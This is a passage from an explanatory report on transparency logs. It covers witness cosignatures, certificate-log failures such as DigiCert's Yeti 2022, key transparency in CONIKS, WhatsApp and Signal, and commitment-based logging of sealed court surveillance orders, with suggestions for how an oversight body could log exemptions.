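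C2SP's specification now has each witness date its cosignature. The date means that the witness had seen no larger consistent tree from the log by then. A monitor that requires cosignatures dated Friday will therefore reject Wednesday's checkpoint with its original cosignatures. For Wednesday's checkpoint to be accepted with a quorum of seven out of ten, at least four of the witnesses that signed Thursday's checkpoint would have to sign it on Friday, falsely stating that it was still the latest.

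The monitor also needs to know how often to expect a new signature, because some logs go for weeks without an entry. Valsorda's log publishes a newly signed checkpoint at least once a day, even if nothing has changed. An oversight body that granted two exemptions a year would need to do something similar, or monitors couldn't tell whether there were no new entries or their connection was blocked.

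Nobody can prove afterwards that a witness wrote the correct time. Sigsum's developers compare the problem to an office where people may sign a document only on the date printed on it. Alice signs on time, but Bob forgets and signs two weeks later under the original date. Nothing on the paper shows that he broke the rule. Accepting a witness's timestamp therefore means trusting the witness, and requiring several witnesses reduces reliance on any one of them.

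### Checking the proof before accepting the entry

A cosigned checkpoint protects a client only if the client also checks that the entry is in the tree. The Go programming language's tools already make this check. Google runs a download service for Go modules, which are packages of reusable code. A log called the Go checksum database records the name, version and hash of every module version the service observes. When a programmer downloads a module with `go get`, the command verifies an inclusion proof before accepting the module. If someone has tampered with the module in transit, its hash won't match the log. If Google has logged the hash of a doctored module, the module's author can find the entry, and services such as Source Spotter send email alerts about new entries.

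An SCT gives a browser only the log operator's promise to add the entry. An inclusion proof shows that the entry is already in the tree, and the operator can't leave it out of a later tree without contradicting its own checkpoint.

Requiring witness signatures and a proof delays the use of an entry. Sigsum's early design document describes a log for signatures on software and other files that issues no promises of later inclusion. The signer instead waits for a cosigned checkpoint. The designers expected this to take up to five or ten minutes and accepted that it ruled out uses such as instant certificates. Such a delay would hardly matter to an oversight body granting an exemption, so the body could skip the signed receipt and issue each exemption with an inclusion proof.

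To guard against a split view, Sigsum distributes the inclusion proof together with the cosigned checkpoint. The end user's software makes three checks:

1. The signer's signature on the file's hash is valid.
2. The log entry and the inclusion proof produce the root hash in the checkpoint.
3. The checkpoint comes from a known log and has enough valid cosignatures.

All of these checks work offline, and they still work after the log has shut down. An official could use them to check an exemption at a developer's data centre, but would have to read the log's later entries to see whether the exemption was in force.

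### The witness network in 2026

In the 2024 talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda called the witness network the part of a transparency system "you can't build alone". TrustFabric built the first substantial witness network, OmniWitness. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, OmniWitness covered the Go checksum database, Sigsum, the software-signing service Sigstore, and logs of Android software and computer firmware. Several participants helped run it, but keeping their software and lists of logs up to date was difficult.

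TrustFabric then developed ArmoredWitness, a small device that custodians can plug in and leave running, and 15 custodians now have one. Transparency.dev counts all 15 as a single "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates the system. This is the right way to count them towards a quorum, since they all take their software from one team. A log records the devices' firmware updates, which gives outsiders a chance of noticing a malicious one but does not make the devices independent witnesses.

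A newer project, the Witness Network, keeps open lists of logs that participating witnesses add automatically. Valsorda submitted three lines of text and soon had a handful of witnesses for his directory. The service is free, but much of it was still experimental in 2026:

- In April, Google had witnesses for development and staging, the stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing one for production. The development witness is one of the three in Valsorda's policy, although Google says that nobody should rely on it for any reason.
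- IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness. It had tested the latter with 50,000 logs and promised to support both until December 2029, on a best-effort basis. It had set no launch date for its production witness.
- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". The witness shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs, so one break-in could affect both.

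An oversight body that needed its log to work every day could not depend on these witnesses alone. It might recruit others, such as universities or public audit offices in different countries. It would also have to replace witnesses over the years. A new witness has no stored checkpoint, so it accepts whichever tree the operator shows it first. If the body replaced most of its witnesses at once, it could show the new ones a rewritten history.

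### What witnesses do not check

Witnesses don't read the entries, so if an official grants an exemption for a bribe, the checkpoint that includes it will get the same cosignatures as any other. Syta and colleagues hoped witnesses would also check statements against known policies and refuse to sign those that broke them. But they accepted that sometimes only the authority has the information to tell whether a statement is true.

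C2SP's specification allows witnesses to make additional promises, for example that they have kept a copy of the whole log. An oversight body should ask some of its witnesses to promise this, because an ordinary witness needs to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log. With that checkpoint, it can detect that someone has altered an old inspection report, but it can't recover the original.

Nor can witnesses detect an inspection that never enters the log, because each new checkpoint is still consistent with the last.

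## How logs fail in operation

Most recorded failures of certificate logs have had ordinary causes, such as overloaded databases, configuration mistakes and hardware faults. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025 and classed 16 of them as fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate with an SCT never entered the tree | 6 | 6 |
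| Certificates entered the tree after the merge delay | 5 | 0 |
| An outage lasted several days | 5 | 3 |
| A signed tree head was inconsistent | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| The log's signing key was no longer safe | 1 | 1 |

Ayer lists no case of deliberate deception by a log operator, though he gives the cause of four failures as unknown.

### A flipped bit in Yeti 2022

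Andrew Ayer attributes two of the failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. One of these failures ended DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, computed a root hash for the log's first 65,569,149 entries that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer describes tracing the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The correct hash of that entry was not in the tree, so he flipped each bit of the hash in turn until he got one that was. The two hashes, which he posted to Chrome's policy mailing list, differ only in the first byte, which was b6 instead of b7.

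DigiCert could not repair the log because it had signed a root hash that depended on the wrong value, and nobody knows how to make a certificate that produces a chosen hash. Signing a corrected root hash for the same number of entries would have created the standard evidence of a split view. An earlier fault in the Nimbus 2018 log was easier to fix because the operator could change the entries it served to match the tree it had signed.

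The flipped bit looked like an omission to an auditor. Anyone who held the SCT for that entry would have requested an inclusion proof for the correct hash, which the tree didn't contain. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, wrote that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert. Chrome still retired the log on 21 July because the error would have kept interfering with monitors and auditors.

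The bit flipped before DigiCert signed the tree head, so recomputing the root hash on a second computer before signing would have caught the error while it could still be fixed. That check is a heavy burden for a log with 65 million entries, but an oversight body with only a few hundred entries could recompute its whole tree on two machines before every signature.

### A signing key that may have leaked

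Monitors could not have detected the problem with DigiCert's CT2 log. On 3 May 2020 the company stopped adding certificates to it after determining that flaws in Salt, a program for administering servers, might have exposed the key that signs SCTs. It told CAs to replace any SCTs they had received from CT2 since the previous afternoon, though DigiCert (2020) did not believe anyone had used the key outside the log's normal operation. The log's contents could not confirm or refute that belief, because someone who forged an SCT would have had no reason to put the certificate in the log.

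Google set CT2's retirement for 19 May but continued to accept the log's old SCTs. Rejecting them altogether would have stopped legitimate certificates from working. Ayer thought accepting them was safe, since browsers also require an SCT from a current log.

### Certificates that arrived late or not at all

After signing an SCT for a certificate, a log may add the certificate late because it has fallen behind, or never add it because its software has lost track of it. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) describes in unusual detail how three DigiCert logs, Nessie 2025, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, failed in this way.

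Google told DigiCert on 17 March 2025 that it was exceeding the merge delay. DigiCert's engineers looked the next day and reported no major problem. Around 19 March someone began submitting far more finished certificates than usual, about three times as many to Nessie, nine times to Sphinx and twelve times to Wyvern. Nessie's database needed at least 20,000 storage operations a second but was limited to 10,000. By 27 March Chrome's SCT auditing was regularly reporting certificates that Sphinx and Wyvern had not added within the merge delay. DigiCert then found certificates in Nessie's database that had not entered the tree after several days, and on 31 March it gave up all three logs.

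DigiCert's own alerts had been going off since at least 20 March, but the engineers responsible for responding didn't know the log software and had no written instructions for handling the alerts. In the report, Blevins also blames alert fatigue, which was part of the reason Cloudflare missed the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

O'Brien advised operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as a log malfunctions. CAs can use another log when one rejects a certificate, but they can't tell when a log accepts a certificate and then fails to add it. DigiCert followed this advice a month later, when Blevins (2025) reported problems with another log in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*. This time most of the load came from people reading the log. Their downloads slowed the database so much that a backlog of new certificates built up, waiting to be added to the tree. DigiCert closed submissions on 29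 April, added 12 database servers and reopened on 2 May. Chrome retired the log in July after what Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, called unrecoverable errors.

Ayer recommends that a log sign an SCT only after it has stored a signed tree head that covers the certificate. An overloaded log would then make submitters wait instead of issuing SCTs for certificates it can't add in time. He also wants operators to store entries as simple files instead of in databases, and to use software that tolerates configuration mistakes. He estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

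Two later incidents did less damage. In December 2025, TrustAsia's hetu2027 log began producing hash errors for its entries, which suggested that its tree was corrupted. TrustAsia suspended submissions for about eleven hours. In *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*, Yang (2025) then traced the errors to a database driver and found the tree intact. In March 2026, Sectigo's Elephant2026h1 log fell below the 99% availability that Chrome requires. In *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)*, Stradling (2026) reports that a server crashed under heavy load, and that a second crashed when staff moved the first server's work to the remaining servers.

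### Faults that look like fraud

In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, so the same key signed two different trees. In 2020 another operator connected a test log to a database that its production system was using, which spoiled two logs. Both mistakes produced inconsistent signed tree heads, the same evidence that a deliberate split view would leave. The signatures prove that the operator broke the rule, but they do not show why.

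A dispute in May 2026 concerned what counts as proof that a log operator broke its promise to include a certificate on time. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) reported an entry in a log awaiting approval whose timestamp was earlier than the previous entry's by more than the maximum merge delay (MMD). This suggested that the operator had promised to include the certificate and then added it too late. The operator replied that it had never returned a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) for that certificate, so it had broken no promise.

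Ayer argued that the operator's signed tree head covered the timestamp and should count as much as a signed SCT. He was worried about backdating. Chrome accepts certificates from some distrusted CAs only if they were issued before a cutoff date, which it checks using each certificate's earliest SCT. A log operator could help such a CA by backdating an SCT, and would be unlikely to send that SCT to anyone who might report it. An auditor could still find the false date in the log's entries, but this would help only if the entries counted as evidence. Philippe Boneff of Google agreed that the timestamps were suspicious, but doubted that they proved a missed merge delay in a log that adds each certificate before it returns an SCT. Ayer wanted to avoid a precedent that would let a dishonest operator use the same excuse. He did not want this log refused over a short lapse that the operator had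 already worked to prevent.

### Why browsers can afford to retire a log

Browser makers rarely have to decide whether an operator is lying, because they can retire the log either way. Each certificate carries an SCT from at least one other log, so browsers still accept it and monitors can still find it there. Without those other copies, retiring Yeti 2022 would have made browsers reject the certificates in it, and monitors would have had only a damaged record to search.

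The copies need to be with different operators, because one company's logs often fail together. Besides the three logs in March 2025, DigiCert lost Yeti 2022-2 and Yeti 2023 to the same database trouble (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). If all the logs behind a certificate fail, its owner has to replace it early, though Ayer considers this the least likely of several reasons for early replacement.

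Retiring a log still causes problems. A replacement log takes around 100 days to enter service, because Chrome first monitors it and then has to distribute the updated log list. Some other apps had copied Chrome's list without permission, and Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* reports severe breakage among them when the list changed.

If an oversight body had only one log and its tree stopped matching its entries, officials could blame a cosmic ray, and outsiders would have to accept that explanation or reject the only official record. The body should therefore enter each act in at least two logs run by different organisations, so that it can abandon a faulty log without having to establish whether anyone corrupted it deliberately.

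### Who runs the logs and what it costs

*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) names eight log operators: Cloudflare, Geomys, IPng Networks, and five that also issue certificates (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia). Much of the record therefore depends on companies whose work it is supposed to expose.

Log operators use much of their capacity to serve readers. Luke Valenta of Cloudflare wrote in the Yeti 2025 discussion that his company's logs had received over a billion requests for entries in a week, but only about 3,000 for inclusion proofs. People who download everything therefore do almost all of the checking. Let's Encrypt put a cache in front of its logs to serve these readers, which reduced the number of open database connections by 90%.

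Monitors have to store what they download. SSLMate's database of all the logs is 51 TB, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Sectigo's free service crt.sh fell well behind the logs after 30 October 2024, and the company was still working on the problem in January, according to its *Backlog on monitored logs*. A year later Kurt Roeckx, who also monitors logs, said he would probably stop following some of them because he lacked the resources.

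### Closing finished logs

Operators divide certificates among logs by expiry date, which lets them shut a log down once everything in it has expired. This division also causes mistakes. GoDaddy reported in 2025 that it had issued 5,079 certificates with an SCT from a log for the wrong expiry period, so the certificates did not meet Apple's requirements.

Closing a log too early can also set off false alarms. On 19 January, Valsorda (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that Geomys had taken a finished log offline. Chrome still listed the log as usable, and Ayer warned that monitors would raise the alarm because a log they can't read might contain certificates they have missed. Valsorda brought it back online the same day. O'Brien (2022) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* that DigiCert switched off its first log, CT1, in January 2022, before Chrome had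 retired it.

Old logs are getting harder to keep. Google used to copy other operators' logs, and Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022) describes using one of those copies to recover the correct data for 370 corrupted entries. But Google had gradually stopped copying new logs, and Boneff (2026) said in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that Google would close the remaining copies and direct readers to the Internet Archive. The Tuscolo 2025h2 log exceeded the Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so Geomys distributes it by BitTorrent.

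People rarely need the record of an expired certificate, but an exemption from ten years ago may matter a great deal after an accident. An oversight body could split its log by year, but it should keep every year online. It would also have to begin each new log with the final checkpoint of the last. Otherwise it could drop a whole year without detection, because no consistency proof links one log to the next.

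### Private names

If the owner of shop.com gets a certificate for a server called merger-talks.shop.com, her competitors can read that name in the log. She could use a private CA, whose certificates browsers accept even if they aren't logged. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) object in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* that she would have to install the CA's root certificate on every device, and that an intruder who took over the CA could intercept all the traffic from those devices. A wildcard certificate for *.shop.com also hides the server's name, but then the log doesn't show which servers use the certificate.

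CAs used to offer unlogged certificates for such cases. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs* says customers have been unable to opt out of logging since 1 June 2026. DigiCert (2026) attributes this to Chrome's rules for trusted CAs, which now require logging. Previously, Chrome only rejected certificates that lacked SCTs.

Eskandarian and colleagues propose that the log replace the private part of a domain name with a commitment, a value that can match only that name but doesn't reveal it. An ordinary hash wouldn't hide the name well enough, because a competitor could hash likely names and look for a match. If the log still showed shop.com, the owner could notice a certificate she had not ordered. But strangers could no longer search the hidden part of the name, and a stranger exposed CrossCert by searching for "test" and "example".

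### Unlawful entries and requests for deletion

An append-only log can also publish material its operator never wanted. Certificate logs limit this risk by accepting only certificates from known CAs. Ayer points out that without this restriction, someone could add an unlimited number of certificates to a log. Valsorda's key directory is open to anyone with an email address, and he worried that a user might submit an offensive message disguised as a key. His entries are too short to hold a picture, but a log that accepted whole documents might receive unlawful images or a stranger's medical records.

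An operator who had to remove such a document could delete the text and keep its hash in the tree. The proofs for all other entries would still work, but nobody could read the deleted one. Valsorda plans for this by logging only the hash of each key and keeping the key itself in an ordinary database. But a monitor then can't tell whether the operator has lost a key or is hiding a false one, so he saves each key before he logs its hash.

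He handles requests for deletion in a similar way. The log identifies users by values that only the operator can compute from their email addresses, using a verifiable random function. If a user asks to leave, the operator stops giving out her value, so nobody new can find her entries. Other users can still monitor their own keys, but an outsider can no longer check whether the directory ever gave out a false key in the name of the user who left.

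An oversight body that logged only hashes could hide an embarrassing exemption by claiming to have lost the file. To prevent this, it could deposit a copy of each document with an independent archive before adding the hash to the log. Anyone with access to the archive could then check the copy against the hash.

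## Key transparency and logs with hidden names

Anyone can read the domain names in a certificate log. A messaging service also needs an outside check on the keys it hands out, but if it published them the same way, strangers could see who has an account.

When Bob starts an encrypted chat with Alice, his app asks the messaging service for her public key. An intruder who controls the service's server can send Bob a different key, read his messages, re-encrypt them with Alice's real key and pass them on without either of them noticing. WhatsApp and Signal have long let users detect this by comparing a code, in person or over another channel. The code is 60 digits long on WhatsApp, and comparing it is impractical in large groups. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2023), notes that a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and that members have to compare again when someone joins or changes phones.

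Key transparency replaces the comparison with a verifiable directory. Everyone who looks up Alice should get the same key, so if her own app finds the right one there, Bob's app has received it too. In *CONIKS*, Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) worked out how to do this without publishing the names. They also wanted users not to need the monitors that Certificate Transparency depends on, because they doubted that anyone independent would watch a small provider's log for free.

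### Giving each name a hidden place

In CONIKS, the provider turns each name into an index, a string of bits that determines where the entry goes in a tree of hashes:

```
index = HASH(VRF(name))
```

A verifiable random function (VRF) can be computed only with a secret key, which only the provider has. The provider can also prove that the result is correct, and anyone can check the proof with the matching public key. Without the secret key, strangers can't test likely usernames themselves, as they could with an ordinary hash. They have to ask the provider about each name, and the provider can limit the number of lookups.

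Each name must have only one valid index. Otherwise the provider could store Alice's real key at one index and a false key at another, then show the first to Alice and the second to Bob. Both would receive valid proofs for the same signed root.

The 2015 design used a simpler function whose results only had to be unpredictable. Melara and colleagues later switched to a VRF. They then had to correct a security error they had copied from an older paper, after Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin found it.

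To place an entry, the provider starts at the root and goes left for each 0 in the index and right for each 1, until no other entry shares the bits used so far. There it puts a leaf with the hash

```
HASH(leaf marker || nonce || index || depth || commitment)
```

The nonce is a random value for the whole tree, and the depth is the number of bits used to reach the leaf. The commitment fixes the user's name and keys without revealing them. The provider opens the commitment for people who look up that user.

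At regular intervals, called epochs, the provider signs the root:

```
signed root = SIGN(time || previous time || root hash
                   || HASH(previous signed root) || policies)
```

The signed root is the CONIKS version of a checkpoint. Each signed root contains the hash of the one before it, so a provider that shows Alice and Bob different roots even once must keep them on separate chains forever. A new user can receive messages before the next epoch because the provider gives her a signed promise, much like an SCT, to add her key to the next version of the tree.

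### Proving that a name has no key

Suppose a very small service has four users and four-bit indices. Real indices would be 256 bits long.

```
                    root
                /          \
              0              1
            /   \          /   \
          00     01      10     11
        Alice    Bob    /  \    empty
        0010    0111  100   101
                     Carol  Dan
                     1001   1011
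```

To prove that Carol's key is in the directory, the provider opens her commitment and sends the hashes at 101, 11 and 0. Alice's app computes the root hash from these, as with any inclusion proof. It also checks the VRF proof that Carol's index is 1001.

Now suppose Alice wants to write to Erin, who has no account. The provider proves that Erin's index would be 0101. The first two bits lead to position 01, where there is already a leaf with a different index, 0111. The provider sends the contents of that leaf without opening the commitment, along with the hashes at 00 and 1. Alice's app computes the rest:

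```
hash at 01 = HASH(leaf marker || nonce || 0111 || 2 || commitment)
hash at 0  = HASH(hash at 00 || hash at 01)
root hash  = HASH(hash at 0 || hash at 1)
```

If the result matches the signed root, Erin has no key in this version of the directory. If she had one, two indices would begin with 01, and the tree would have a fork there instead of a leaf. The provider could hide a key for Erin elsewhere in the tree, but apps would reject it because its path would not match her index.

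The search can also end at an empty position. If Frank's index is 1110, the first two bits lead to 11, and the provider proves that this position is empty by sending the hashes at 10 and 0.

Alice learns that an entry exists at index 0111, but not that it belongs to Bob. It might not belong to anyone, since CONIKS lets providers add dummy entries to hide how many users they have.

A certificate log has no comparable short proof of absence. Its entries are in order of arrival, so someone would have to read all of them to be sure that none was a certificate for shop.com.

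Proofs in a CONIKS tree stay short even for a very large service. With about four billion users, a lookup requires 33 hashes, a 96-byte proof of the index and a 64-byte signature, which total 1,216 bytes.

### Checking one's own entry

The provider can still put a false key at Alice's correct index, so her app looks up her name in every epoch and compares the result with the keys she uses. Melara and colleagues calculated that with hourly epochs, four billion users and 1% of them changing keys each day, these checks would take about 17.6 kB a day.

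Other people can't do this check for her, because they can't tell a false key from the new key that the provider publishes when Alice replaces a lost phone. If she complains about a false key, the provider can claim that she requested the change, and she can't prove otherwise. CONIKS offers a stricter setting in which the old key must sign the new one, so other users' apps reject a change that Alice didn't authorise. But a user who loses her key under this setting can't regain control of her username. Melara and colleagues thought most people needed the more lenient setting.

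Alice's check protects Bob only if both of them see the same signed root. In CONIKS, providers audit one another, and each user's app asks a few of these auditors at random which root they have received. Suppose a dishonest provider shows one root to Alice and to a share f of the auditors, and another to Bob and the remaining auditors. If Alice and Bob each ask k auditors, the chance that neither notices is

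```
(f × (1 − f))^k ≤ (1/4)^k
```

The provider is most likely to avoid detection when f is one half. Even then, if Alice and Bob ask five auditors each, the chance that neither notices is below 0.1%. If a tenth of the auditors collude with the provider, that chance rises to about 0.3%.

### Auditing updates without seeing names

CONIKS auditors compare signed roots but don't check what changed in the tree. A provider could therefore replace Alice's key at noon and restore it an hour later. To be sure this hasn't happened, her app has to check every epoch. If epochs are hourly, it would have 168 to check after a week offline.

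SEEMless, a 2019 design, keeps each new key as a separate entry by including a version number when it computes the index. Alice's app can then request her key history and see a false key that appeared while her phone was off. *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach for very large services, with a tree that uses less memory and a protocol for giving all users the same roots.

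The key history is only reliable if someone checks that the provider never removes an old version. An auditor can do this with proofs of absence, because such a proof shows that a new entry doesn't overwrite anything. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft internet standard, set out the procedure. If Erin joins the small service above, it works roughly like this:

1. The service sends the auditor Erin's index, 0101, a commitment to her key, and the proof that the old tree had no entry at that index.
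2. The auditor uses the proof to recompute the old root hash and compares it with the one it has stored.
3. It replaces the leaf at 01 with a fork, puts Erin's leaf at 010 and Bob's at 011, and computes the new root hash.
4. If the update's timestamp is no earlier than the last one, the auditor signs the new version.

The auditor has seen indices and commitments but no names or keys, so it can't tell whether the key in Erin's entry is hers.

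### WhatsApp, Apple and Signal

WhatsApp announced its directory in April 2023 and has since made it available on Android and iOS. The directory holds billions of entries, and users register or replace tens of thousands of keys a minute. Meta found that no server could add them one at a time at this rate, so WhatsApp queues them and adds them in batches, which delays their appearance in the directory. If a user deletes her account, WhatsApp removes her keys but can't remove the evidence that they existed.

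Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's key directory. According to Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Cloudflare checks that the epochs follow one another without a gap and that it has seen only one version of each, then signs each epoch with the time. It separately checks that each batch only adds entries, because this takes much more computation. WhatsApp publishes the proofs, and Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* describes a tool that lets anyone repeat this check. When users open a contact's security code page, WhatsApp now verifies the contact's key automatically.

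Apple launched a log for iMessage in 2023 as part of Contact Key Verification, a feature that users have to turn on. The encrypted email provider Proton also launched one.

Signal followed on 11 August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) names two outside auditors, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) adds that the app also requires a signature from a third auditor, which Signal runs. All three must have endorsed the directory's history within the past seven days, so a malicious server could show someone a false version for at most a week before the app displayed a warning. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software independently of Signal's and receives no payment for running it.

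Signal has two outside auditors, far fewer than the large pool Melara and colleagues assumed when they calculated the chance of detection. But every app requires both auditors' signatures, so anyone maintaining a lasting split view would need both companies' help or their signing keys.

Signal's app checks its own user's entry automatically, but it checks a contact's entry only when the user opens the safety number screen and requests it. Yen says that Bob should look up Alice's key regularly, because an intruder could add a false key and later restore the real one. This part of the protection therefore depends on Bob remembering to check. He also needs Alice's phone number, so he can't use the feature for someone he knows only by username. The feature also doesn't reveal that an intruder has taken over Alice's account, since the intruder's key is then the one registered for it.

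Users may also miss the warning. According to Trail of Bits, if the app finds an unexpected key for its own user, it reports that automatic verification "is currently unavailable for your device". Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* mentions harmless reasons why verification can be unavailable, such as changed phone numbers and incorrect clock settings, and says that a missing or changing status does not indicate a compromised chat. This will usually be true, but a user under attack would read the same reassurance.

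### The draft standard

Signal based its system on an earlier version of McMillion and Linker's draft, with some changes. The draft combines two kinds of tree because a tree arranged by index is easy to search but has no short consistency proof, while a log arranged by time has one but is hard to search. For each new version of the index tree, the service therefore adds a log entry containing that version's root hash and the time.

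Bob's app can find where Alice's key first appeared without reading the whole log. It starts with an entry near the middle, checks whether the key was in that version of the index tree, and repeats this with the earlier or later half. Yen calculates that the app would need to examine at most 30 entries in a log of a billion. Alice's app follows the same search rule, so it can check the versions that Bob's app relies on and skip the rest.

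The service also has to prove that Bob has received Alice's latest key. If the latest is version 6, it proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 are in the tree and version 7 is not, and then that versions 5 and 6 are. The service can't convince anyone that version 8 exists, because the proof for any higher version requires version 7 to be in the tree.

An oversight body could use the same method to stop developers from relying on withdrawn exemptions. If the body recorded each change to an exemption as a new version, with the withdrawal as the last, an official could require the developer to prove that the version it presented was the latest. The proof would have to refer to a recent checkpoint, and it would not reveal a withdrawal that the body never recorded.

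McMillion and Linker also set rules for how often users must check. The operator chooses a "reasonable monitoring window", and roughly once in each window the protocol designates a log entry that every user must check. An auditor won't accept the removal of a key unless the key was present in at least one of these entries. As long as the auditor is honest, a false key therefore can't appear and vanish between two of Alice's required checks. But if she stays offline longer than the operator keeps log entries available, she may never find out about a false key.

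The standard was still unfinished in late 2026. McMillion and Linker published a new version of the protocol on 2 November, and the working group could still change it. McMillion's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a companion document on the system's security properties and deployment, was further along. By the middle of the year, IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* showed that the working group had reached consensus on it, though McMillion issued another revision in November.

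### Who can check a hidden entry

The working group's charter, reproduced in IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans) Internet Drafts*, calls for a system that needs little or no action from users. Their devices can do most of the work, but the devices have to come online regularly and store what they received before. McMillion and Linker say an app that doesn't store this history gains almost nothing over checking the service's signature.

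Messaging services can rely on people to check their own entries because a false key harms the person it is listed under. An oversight body could not rely on developers in the same way, because a developer has little reason to report an exemption it should not have received. If the body also hid the developers' names and let each developer look up only its own entries, the people the exemption put at risk could not see it either. Auditors could confirm that the body had not deleted the entry, but they would not know whose it was or what it allowed. The body would therefore have to let someone with no stake in the exemption, such as a court or a public audit office, look up any developer and read the documents behind the commitments.

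## Recording secret official acts without publishing them

A key directory can hide users' names from strangers and still be checked, because each user checks her own entry. Someone under secret surveillance can't check the record of it, since the surveillance works only while she doesn't know about it. American courts issue thousands of secret surveillance orders a year. One judge's proposal for counting them led to a detailed design for logging official acts that must stay secret for a time.

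### Orders that stay sealed

American law enforcement agencies can ask a federal magistrate judge to order a company to hand over a customer's emails or phone location. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs these orders. Judges often seal them, which keeps them off the public record, and forbid the company to tell the customer.

A seal should last only as long as the investigation needs it. *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (Smith, 2012) reports that magistrate judges in Houston, where Stephen Smith was one, issued 3,886 surveillance orders between 1995 and 2007 that were sealed "until further order of the court". In 2008, 99.8% of them were still sealed, because judges almost never have reason to return to such a case. A 2008 ruling from the same district, *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders*, concluded that the law required a fixed expiry date for seals,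 but a ruling at that level does not bind other judges.

Nobody knew how many secret orders courts issued nationally. Smith estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 in 2006. He started with the number of completely sealed cases counted by the courts' own research centre, added a projection from the dockets of three districts, and assumed that 60% of sealed orders concerned electronic surveillance. The 60% came from Houston alone, so the total is rough. Techdirt's *US Court System Just Another Extension Of The Government's Ongoing Opacity Project* (2016) quotes a later estimate, admittedly a guess, that federal and state courts together could issue more than half a million a year.

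Higher courts seldom review these orders. The target has the best reason to appeal but doesn't know about the order. The company knows, but its own privacy isn't at stake and it recovers most of its costs. The government can appeal when a judge refuses an order, but it would risk a binding ruling against it and can instead wait for a more willing judge.

Smith proposed a one-page public cover sheet for each application. The prosecutor would name the agency, the legal authority, the kind of data sought, the type of crime and the company receiving the order. The prosecutor would also list related cases and state how long the seal and any delay in notifying the target should last. Researchers could compile statistics from the sheets, and anyone could see that a sealed order existed and ask for it once the seal had expired.

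But with only a cover sheet, readers could not tell whether a document the court released five years later was the order the judge had signed. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds cryptography to Smith's idea.

### Committing to a document without showing it

The commitments that hide names in a key directory can also hide court orders. The simplest kind adds a random value to the document before hashing it:

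```
C = HASH(document || random value)
```

The judge publishes C and keeps the document and the random value secret. To open the commitment later, she publishes both, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with C.

The commitment is hiding if readers can learn nothing about the document from C. The hash function makes it binding, which means the judge can't open it to a different document.

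Without the random value, a short document would be as easy to guess as a private domain name. An ordinary computer could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within hours and see which one gave C. Frankle and colleagues add a 256-bit random value, so someone testing a single phone number would have to try it with about 10^77 values. The judge needs a new random value for each order. If she reused one, two orders for the same number would have the same commitment, and readers would know that someone was under surveillance twice.

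This kind of hiding lasts only while attackers lack the computing power to break it, and anyone can copy a commitment from a public log and keep attacking it for decades. For national security records, Frankle and colleagues suggest commitments whose contents stay hidden however much computing power an attacker has. One example is the Pedersen commitment. For every possible document, some random value would produce the same Pedersen commitment, so the commitment doesn't reveal which document was used. Its binding is weaker, however, because a judge with enough computing power could find one of those other random values and open the commitment to a false document.

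### What the judge, the agency and the company post

AUDIT, the system Frankle and colleagues propose, uses a public append-only log. The courts' central administrative office, the Supreme Court or a group of appeal courts might run it. Suppose an agency requests a suspect's emails and a judge approves the request.

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires. She can also post some or all of the cover sheet.
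2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and checks the request against the agency's commitment. It then posts a commitment to the data it is handing over, with a proof that the order covers them, and sends the data.

The public can read the log and check the proofs. It learns that a judge issued an order and that an agency and a company acted on it, but not whom the order concerned.

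The company acts as the relying party, much as a browser does with a certificate. If it refuses requests that are not on the log, the agency has to log them. This could have helped in a case Frankle and colleagues mention, in which a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 allegedly forged judges' signatures to keep a wiretap going for about a year. Under AUDIT, a forger without a judge's signing key could not create the judge's commitment that the request must match.

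Sometimes the existence of an entry reveals too much. In an area with little crime, a criminal group might change its behaviour if it saw that the local judge had approved any surveillance at all. Judges could instead use a signature that shows only that some judge in the region, or in the country, posted the entry.

### Proving that a request matches an order

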